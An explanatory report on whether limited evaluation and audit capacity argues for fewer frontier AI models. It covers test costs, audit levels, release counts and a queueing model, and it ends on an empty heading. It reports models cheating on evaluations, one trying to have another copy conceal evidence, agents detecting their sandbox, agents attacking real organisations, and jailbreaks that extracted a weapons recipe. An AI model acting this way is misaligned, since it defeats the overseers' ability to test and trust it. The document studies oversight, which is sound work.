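# Evaluation and Audit Capacity as an Argument for Fewer Frontier AI Models

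## What is the argument that scarce oversight calls for fewer models?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models at great expense and offer them to the public, to selected customers or only to their own staff. Since 2023, government institutes and independent organisations have tested some of them before release, looking for dangerous abilities, such as help with a cyber-attack or a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards. These testers do not have the people or the time to test every model. Possible solutions include training and hiring more testers, or having fewer models to test.

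### The terms

The cutoff for calling a model "frontier" is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier as long as its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, an unchanged model can leave the frontier because others have overtaken it.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, a team might spend two weeks trying to get a chatbot to give a recipe for a nerve agent. An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims and practices, using non-public information. Auditors might read internal records and interview staff to find out whether the company did the safety work it advertises. More models require more evaluations, while the number of audits depends mainly on the number of companies.

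Evaluators are bodies outside the developer that do either job. The best-known government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. Much of evaluators' access to models is voluntary. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

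Most frontier developers keep their models on their own servers, but anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters ("weights") of an open-weight model. People make modified versions, called derivatives, by fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples), merging the weights of several models, or compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes an early example, in which Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small version of Meta's LLaMA on outputs from ChatGPT and named the result Alpaca. Brundage and colleagues limit their auditing proposal to closed models because only part of it applies to weights that anyone can copy.

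### The argument in five steps

1. Frontier models need outside examination before release.
2. Evaluators can examine only so many.
3. If there were fewer models, evaluators would examine each one more deeply.
4. Deeper examination would lower the total risk.
5. So policy should favour fewer models.

The central claim is that if evaluation capacity is fixed, having fewer models leaves more time to evaluate each one. With a hypothetical 600 expert-days a year, evaluators could give twenty models 30 days each, or ten models 60. The argument holds only if the total stays at 600 when the number of models falls to ten, and if the extra 30 days per model are useful.

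### What would support or defeat each step

Brundage and colleagues describe two weaknesses of self-testing that make outside examination necessary. Developers do not fully understand the external risks of what they build, and launch dates put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* adds that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. The best evidence for outside testing is a record of problems that outsiders found and developers then fixed, and Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding some of these. A long run of outside tests that found nothing new would weaken the case for outside testing, as would evidence that most harm comes from models used inside the company or from changes made after launch. The claim that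 testing should happen before release is weaker than the claim that outsiders should do it, because Brundage and colleagues say an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

The AI Safety Institute (2024) acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to evaluate all released models. It chose among them by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely accessible a model would be. The institute wrote this in February 2024, when it was three months old. Better evidence of a shortage would compare the number of new frontier models with the number that evaluators had examined to a stated depth. The number of tests alone proves little, because an automated question set and a months-long study with human experts can each count as one test.

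Oversight can also be limited by a lack of access, which reducing the number of models would not fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several obstacles to the investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Of these obstacles, only the volume of material reflects a shortage of staff.

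*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives some reason to think that if evaluators had fewer models to test, they would test each one more deeply. In a short window they can try basic prompting and obvious attacks, while a longer one lets them design, adapt and debug their tests properly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accordingly calls for developers to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But the paper's analysis assumes constant staffing, which a sceptic would question. A government that sees half as many models may decide that it needs half as many testers, and a developer with fewer rivals may still hand over its model a fortnight before launch. Evidence that evaluators did deeper work in quiet periods than in crowded ones would support the claim that fewer models would lead to deeper testing.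 The claim would fail if depth turned out to depend on access or budgets, whatever the number of models.

Deeper evaluation also lowers risk only if somebody acts on the findings. The AI Safety Institute said its tests did not certify that a model was safe, and it left release decisions to the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the US federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Cases in which a serious fault surfaced only late in a long evaluation, and the developer then repaired it, would be evidence that depth lowers risk. But risk may not fall even if every test improves. If a whole economy runs on three models, a fault that examiners miss in one of them reaches a great many people at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of this kind of failure in finance and healthcare,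 though it adds that no reliable method exists for predicting how such failures would spread.

Even if all four steps hold, the policy conclusion needs two more premises: that no remedy with fewer drawbacks would do the same job (more evaluators, for instance, or lighter checks for weaker models), and that the drawbacks of having fewer models would not outweigh the extra safety. One of these drawbacks is political. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) caution in *Frontier AI Regulation* that licensing developers could centralise power in the companies that hold the licences. They also see a continuing risk of regulatory capture, in which rules drift towards the interests of the industry whose expertise the regulator depends on. Judging whether the extra safety justifies these risks requires comparing policies, and cannot be done by measuring evaluators' output alone.

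### Four meanings of "fewer"

The word "fewer" hides four different proposals.

Having **fewer developers** reduces the number of organisations an auditor has to get to know, but not necessarily the number of models, since one company can release as many as it likes. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a statute on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, much as American law treats financial firms and insurers. Under such a statute, the number of companies would matter more than the number of models.

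**Fewer base models.** A base model is one that a developer trains from scratch and that others then build on. If ten companies built their products on three base models instead of ten, evaluators would have three underlying systems to understand, and some of what they learned about each would carry over to the products built on it. Concentration, meaning that a few developers or base models account for most frontier AI use, can therefore arise at the level of base models without any company leaving the market.

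**Fewer releases.** The same companies would release major models less often, say one a year instead of four. This most directly addresses the bottleneck in pre-deployment testing, which has to fit into the weeks before a launch. But a company can keep using unreleased models internally. Outsiders would then have fewer chances to examine models, even though as many powerful ones would exist as before.

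**Fewer open-weight releases.** This is meant to limit derivatives, which no evaluator could examine one by one. It would not change the number of closed frontier models, but it might spare evaluators some work on them. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

A merger of two laboratories achieves the first of these but perhaps none of the others. Evidence for one version of the argument often does not support another, and most of the existing writing is about developers.

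### Who has made the argument

Writers imply the full argument far more often than they state it. The most closely related works each supply only one or two of the steps from the need for examination to a policy of fewer models.

*Certified Safe* (2024) comes closest to making this argument. It proposes approval regulation, under which a company may not deploy a frontier model until a regulator has certified it, as with aircraft in the United States. It warns that more firms, more sites and more varied designs would make the scrutiny of each project less reliable, and says that a regulator with few certifications in progress at once can finish sooner with a smaller staff. This is almost exactly the third step of the argument. But the paper treats a small number of firms as fortunate and proposes no policy to bring it about. It rates the problem as "shallow" because training costs, which it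 estimates could reach $1 billion a model by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, should keep most firms out anyway. It concedes that cheaper computing would bring many more firms over a fixed threshold, and suggests raising the threshold or applying graded levels of scrutiny in that case, but does not suggest capping the number of models. It also lists the possibility that approval rules would squeeze out small firms as a drawback of the proposal.

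The literature on safety cases contains a second partial statement of the argument. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, with evidence for each claim, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and railways must approve one before they grant a licence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) compares this approach with specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Officials can check compliance with such rules fairly mechanically, but each safety case needs its own review and a good deal of judgement, so every additional one adds substantially to their work.

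Buhl and colleagues list conditions under which safety cases are the better choice. One is that the requirement covers few developers and systems. Only a few companies then bear the cost of compliance, enforcement is cheaper for the regulator, and review is likely to be "more prompt and thorough". Buhl and colleagues think the condition probably holds for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies can afford to build it, but they are unsure whether this will last.

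This is a condition for choosing a regulatory tool, not a call for fewer developers. If the number of developers grew, the natural inference from their comparison would be to rely more on specific rules, not to keep newcomers out. They also recommend building up the capacity to review safety cases, which would close the gap by expanding oversight rather than by limiting the number of developers.

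Vipra and Korinek write that AI safety researchers, whom they do not name, have argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. They seem to accept this, since they conclude that a highly competitive market makes monitoring difficult. But they do not recommend a small field. Monopoly profits could fund faster progress towards more dangerous models, and large incumbents are better placed to capture the regulator, which would undermine the oversight that concentration had made easier. They advise keeping the market open to challengers and holding existing firms to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also treats the small number of frontier firms as convenient, because the law can cover them without a massive near-term increase in state capacity.

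Some better-known arguments for fewer AI companies have little to do with a shortage of evaluators. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* favours mergers or cooperation between rival developers because companies that believe they are in a race may take less care. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* assesses a single project partly by its effects on racing and on protection against theft.

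Critics have noticed that little of the reasoning has been written down. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyber-attacks and biological weapons. He finds the wish to centralise access understandable, but calls it one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate. His objection goes beyond evaluation capacity to whether a handful of private companies should decide who may work at the frontier at all. Advocates of fewer developers would still have to answer it.

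## What does it take to examine one frontier model?

A basic outside examination of a frontier model takes from a week to a few months, depending on how many risks the evaluators cover and how thoroughly they test for them. Skilled people's time appears to be the main expense, since a single automated test run often costs around $10. AISI and METR have both described how they do this work, but they give more detail about time and computing than about how many people it takes.

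### Getting access and setting up the model

The evaluator and the developer first agree on which versions of the model the evaluator will test, what else it may see and what it may publish. When METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

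In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The time available depends on the developer. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025.

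METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff prepare a model for testing. If the model is unreleased, they set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. If it is open-weight, they have to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and retains no data, because METR keeps its test tasks private. They then try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work over many steps. A poor scaffold can make a capable model look weak. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds of late 2024 raised success rates on a set of software problems by almost 40% compared with a minimal scaffold.

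### Automated tests and long agent tasks

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests to run. AISI has private sets for chemistry and biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A language model marks the answers using expert-written rubrics.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) estimates that automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Under the scheme AISI was then piloting, a worrying result would trigger another one to two weeks of partly manual work. If that also raised concerns, several weeks of intensive testing would follow. AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone because they do not reproduce how people use a model.

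Agent tasks take longer because the model works by itself through many steps, for example to debug a program or break into a computer system. METR runs a model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair.

The best-known recent example is the cyber-attack testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public because it might find and exploit security flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). It completed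 the attack in three attempts and was the first model to do so.

AISI published these findings six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, but examining a frontier model may take longer than that. Testing could have begun before the announcement, and AISI already had the simulated network and earlier models' results for comparison. The findings also covered only cyber-attacks.

The computing for such tests is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At the average price, five runs on each of 78 tasks (the number of AISI cyber tasks in one later analysis) would cost about $3,900. That is roughly a week's pay at the top of AISI's ordinary salary range, which is £145,000 a year, or about $195,000.

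### Red-teaming and studies with people

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to provide dangerous help, often by breaking through its safeguards. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. AISI's red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

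Those six hours are how long a successful attack took a team that had its methods ready. If the team had failed, it would have had to decide when to stop, knowing that another day might produce a way in. Better safeguards therefore take longer to test. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, and it has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

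Red-teaming also covers less ground than automated testing. AISI said in 2024 that its experts usually tried each scenario only once.

Human-uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a task, compared with tools they already have. In one AISI study, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is much closer to what a government cares about than a quiz score. But researchers have to find participants and design harmless tasks that are still informative about harmful ones. AISI considers these studies too slow to run for every danger. It uses them to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then tracks that ability with cheaper automated tests.

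### Analysis, reporting and retesting

Someone then has to interpret the results. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that the proportion of tasks solved is not enough, because two models with similar scores can behave differently. One may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. Bugs in the test software can also distort a score. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs and correct the scores.

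AISI shares the problems it finds with the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the Times. Checking the fix means attacking the model again, and a fix that stops one attack may not stop a variation on it.

Developers also update models for reasons unrelated to any evaluation. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It completed one simulated network, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The April version had never completed Cooling Tower. AISI's earlier findings were out of date within a month, even though the model's name had not changed.

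### Costs that do not depend on the number of models

Evaluators write a question set or build a simulated network once and use it on many models. Access, set-up, test runs, red-teaming, analysis and retesting add new costs for each model.

The fixed work is considerable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's suite of 170 tasks, which skilled contractors attempted so that METR could estimate how long each takes a human. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and moved the suite to new testing software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience answered AISI's question sets to provide a baseline, scoring 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

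Some evaluation work takes the same amount of time however many models there are. This weakens the argument for fewer models, because having fewer saves only the work repeated for each one. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example, who has 600 expert-days a year, spends 300 of them building and maintaining tests. The remaining 300 allow 15 days of individual attention for each of twenty models, or 30 for each of ten. Halving the number of models therefore adds 15 days per model, whereas it would add 30 if all 600 days went to individual models. Examining a twenty-first model as thoroughly as the first twenty would take only 15 more days, although the evaluator spends an average of 30 days per model.

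The fixed cost also depends more on how fast the best models improve than on how many models there are. Once a single model can complete nearly every task in a suite, evaluators need a harder suite, even if only one company still builds frontier models. Having fewer models would reduce this cost only if progress also slowed.

Safeguard testing fits the argument for fewer models better, because much of the work grows with the number of models. Companies protect their models in different ways, and an attack on one may need reworking for another.

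### Why more capable models cost more to examine

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks the model is predicted to complete half the time. Measuring long horizons requires long tasks, and METR has few. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 would take a human eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of those and relies on estimates for the other 26. It considers any measured horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

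Adding longer tasks is slow because each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a specialist a full working week. METR averages only the successful attempts, so failed ones don't count toward the estimate.

AISI has a similar problem with its cyber tests. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. It expects such networks to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and it plans to build defended ones.

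Long tasks also use more computing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a rough scale: a task that takes a person a minute costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's task costs millions, and a week's work costs billions. If evaluators stop a run too early, they may mistake a small budget for a lack of ability. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from about two hours to 14. (This applies to an 80% success rate, stricter than METR's usual 50%.)

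At the per-token price of AISI's most expensive runs, a billion-token run would cost up to $1,200, and ten attempts at a single task up to $12,000. Computing may therefore not stay cheap for the hardest tests. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

Cheating is another difficulty. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment, or uses forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The treatment of such runs changed the result enormously:

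| How METR treated cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, because its own tests had failed to settle the question. The problem extends beyond METR and this model. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

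Models can also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. In April 2026 AISI described running an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

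A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, but found no evidence that they tried to spontaneously. Even so, if a model can tell when it is being tested, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the incidents, which included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, which would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. Another month with the same access would therefore not solve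 the problem.

Finally, the tests have become more dangerous to run. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By October it had changed the security of its testing environment but had more work to do. Evaluators have to pay for this kind of protection however many models they test.

### What different depths of audit can establish

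Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lower levels mostly concern particular systems, and the higher ones the whole company. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
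| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, its chain of thought, some internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous ability or glaring safety failure | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, training-log samples, safety cases, staff interviews | The company followed its stated policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
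| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | There is no undisclosed major training run, and probably no serious concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company is not deceiving auditors, even on a fairly small scale | Wholly new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

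The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly like AAL-1.

On these estimates, $6 million would pay for between ten and twenty AAL-1 audits, or at most six at AAL-2. This seems to favour having fewer models, since the same money could then buy a deeper audit of each, provided that developers supply the documents, interviews and access to internals that AAL-2 requires. An evaluator cannot reach AAL-2 just by spending longer on an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-3, auditors examine the whole company rather than any one model.

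Brundage and colleagues also explain how a thorough examination of one model can mislead. A company may have a well-protected public model while its staff use a riskier one internally. It may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, so that the product no longer matches what the auditors saw. Or it may guard its public service well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditors tested.

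## How many frontier models appear, and how many can be tested before release?

Three American developers alone released at least ten frontier models between the spring and October of 2026, a rate of about 17 a year. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year, so the annual shortage looks small. Models can still go untested, even in a year with enough testers for the total number of launches, because launches come in bunches and evaluators cannot test a model that nobody gives them.

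### Counting releases

The total depends on the counting rule. The table below counts each model that has its own name or version number, was launched to the public or only to selected customers, and appeared in public reports of outside testing. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna count as three models because each would need its own test runs.

| Developer | Model | Launch in 2026 | Outside testing |
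|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April | AISI had it before launch |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable | By June | AISI had it before launch |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | US bodies only |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld from AISI until a US review |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Spring | AISI tested it (timing unclear) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | By summer | METR examined it in June |
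| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Early September | AISI tested it before launch |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Reportedly withheld from AISI until a US review |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld from AISI until a US review |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn | AISI was testing it in October |

The September entries come mostly from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. For the earlier Anthropic models, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release.

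Ten is a minimum, because the list leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, as well as anything launched before the spring. A twelve-month count under the same rule would be higher, and two dozen a year seems a cautious guess.

Other counting rules would give other totals. Counting only each developer's strongest model would leave eight. GPT-6 Sol and Luna would drop out, because LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that the British government called Astra OpenAI's most powerful model. Counting substantial updates would bring the total to eleven by adding the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May. Counting models trained with more than a set amount of computing would give a different figure. For assessing evaluation capacity, the best rule is probably to count whatever needs a fresh round of testing, but outsiders often can't tell how much a developer has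 changed a model.

### What the institutes have tested

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models in the two years since November 2023. Beaumont was AISI's director at the time. The total does not show how thoroughly AISI tested each model, or how many it tested before release.

The American figure is larger but measures something else. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of unreleased models, but others came after release. For example, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

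If CAISI tests one model for cyber-attack skills, again for knowledge of biology, and a third time after the developer repairs a safeguard, it could reasonably report three evaluations. Its 40 evaluations could therefore cover 40 models or far fewer, so they don't show that CAISI has tested more models than AISI. Adding the two institutes' totals wouldn't show that governments have examined 70 models either, also because both institutes had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and have probably tested many of the same models.

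More recent totals would help, since models may be coming out faster in 2026 than when AISI reached 30. The US centre is unlikely to publish one soon. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

### Money and people

In the United States, CAISI receives $10 million a year. AP puts this at about one-eighth of the annual budget of Britain's AISI, which would be roughly $80 million. The British government describes AISI as the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, and the comparison with CAISI, at least, supports that.

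CAISI's $10 million budget may be enough for basic testing. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At those prices, auditing 24 models a year would cost $7 million to $14 million, and CAISI's whole budget would cover 17 to 33 models. The next level of audit costs $1 million or more, so the budget would cover ten at most. In practice it would cover fewer at either level, because CAISI also has to build its tests and do other work. AISI could pay for basic audits of 24 models several times over.

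Figures for staff are less reliable. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview with AISI's chief scientist, gives roughly 100 technical experts among about 200 staff. A figure of 100 therefore probably refers to technical staff, and larger figures to the whole institute. Neither figure is the number of people who test models, because AISI also studies how AI could cause harm, advises ministers, funds outside research and conducts diplomacy.

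A recent private assessment gives some idea of how much work 100 people could do. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. The team will judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly act against their developer's intentions and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. That is two person-years of work, so 100 people who did nothing else could carry out 50 such assessments a year. But Apollo's assessment covers only one kind of risk at one company, and other assessors would have to examine cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

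A rough guess is that the world has a few hundred full-time evaluators. Ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). If AISI is the best-resourced of them, few of the others are likely to have close to 100 technical staff, and private teams such as Apollo's are small. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also report 12,500 jobs in the British industry that has grown up around AISI. But that industry includes think tanks and firms that check all sorts of AI products, and most of its workers have presumably never tested an unreleased frontier model.

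Britain has since promised another £500 million in its latest Budget, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The money is for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the document does not say how much will go to testing. A tenth would be £50 million, equal to most of AISI's current annual budget, although it may be spread over several years.

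### A worked example: two teams and 24 releases

Suppose 24 frontier models come out each year, each needs a four-week test before release, and two teams do the testing. These numbers are illustrative. Each team can do 13 tests a year, so together they can do 26, which looks like enough for every model.

Two teams are not enough if releases arrive at random. In some weeks neither team will have anything to test, and in others a third model will be ready while both are busy. If its developer won't wait, that model is released untested. On these assumptions, about 37% of releases, or nine models a year, come when both teams are busy, even though each team has no model to test about 42% of the time.

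The assumption that developers won't wait is harsh but not absurd. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the next stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that he called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. A developer that waited four weeks for a team to become available would lose a good part of such a lead.

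The 37% comes from the Erlang loss formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 to work out how many lines a telephone exchange needed. A caller who found every line busy was turned away, like a developer who finds every team busy.

The formula starts from the load, *a*, which is the number of releases per week multiplied by the number of weeks each test takes. Here *a* is 24/52 × 4, so about 1.85 teams would be busy on average if a free team were always available for each new release.

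Over a long period, the number of busy teams rises from zero to one as often as it falls from one to zero, so exactly one team must be busy for *a* times as long as neither is. The same balance holds between one busy team and two, but two teams finish their tests twice as fast as one, so both are busy for *a*²/2 times as long as neither is. With a load of *a* = 1.85, the times with zero, one and two teams busy are in the proportions 1 to 1.85 to 1.70, which add up to 4.55. Both teams are therefore busy for 1.70/4.55, or 37%, of the time, and if releases arrive at random, 37% of them arrive when both teams are busy.

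Written out for two teams, the share of releases that go untested is:

(*a*²/2) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2)

For *c* teams, the numerator becomes *a*ᶜ/*c*! and the denominator becomes 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ/*c*!. The result depends only on the average length of the tests, so they need not all take the same time.

| Releases a year | Pattern | Teams | Share untested | Tested a year | Untested a year |
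|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Random | 2 | 37% | 15 | 9 |
| 12 | Random | 2 | 18% | 10 | 2 |
| 24 | Random | 4 | 8% | 22 | 2 |
| 24 | In random groups of three | 2 | 59% | 10 | 14 |
| 24 | Evenly spaced | 2 | 0% | 24 | 0 |

Halving the number of releases cuts the untested share to about 18%, which supports the argument for fewer models. But doubling the number of teams cuts it to about 8%. The load per team is the same in both cases, but four teams do better because four are less likely to all be busy at once than two are. For the same reason, four teams that share their work would miss fewer models than two separate pairs each assigned half the models.

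The formula depends only on the load and the number of teams, so cutting the test from four weeks to two would also bring the untested share down to 18%, with no change in the number of releases. But if there were 12 releases a year and evaluators used the extra time to run eight-week tests, the load would return to 1.85 and 37% of releases would again go untested. An institute with fewer models to test would have to choose how to divide the time saved between testing a larger share of them and examining each one more deeply.

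The last two rows of the table show how much timing matters. If the 24 releases come in eight groups of three, the two teams can test at most two models in each group. About 38% of the groups arrive while the teams are still busy with an earlier group, and none of the models in those groups is tested. In total, 59% of the models go untested. If the same 24 models came out at equal intervals, about 15 days apart, the teams could take alternate releases. Each team would then have 30 days for each 28-day test, and every model would be tested.

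In practice, launches do cluster. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them on 22 September 2026, as ITPro reported, and two more had come out earlier that month. Two testing teams, even if both were free, could not have fully tested all three at once. Spreading out launches would help a great deal without requiring anyone to build fewer models, but some developers would have to wait, and developers have shown little willingness to do that.

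The example leaves out several things that would reduce the number of untested models or the risk they pose. Evaluators often hear of a launch in advance and can plan for it, and they can shorten a test or split a team. AISI and its American counterpart both test models, so one may test a model that the other misses. Most importantly, a sensible evaluator would drop a weaker model to make room for a more dangerous one, rather than turn models away at random. Nine untested models out of 24 would be much less worrying if they were the nine least capable.

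### Limits that more staff would not remove

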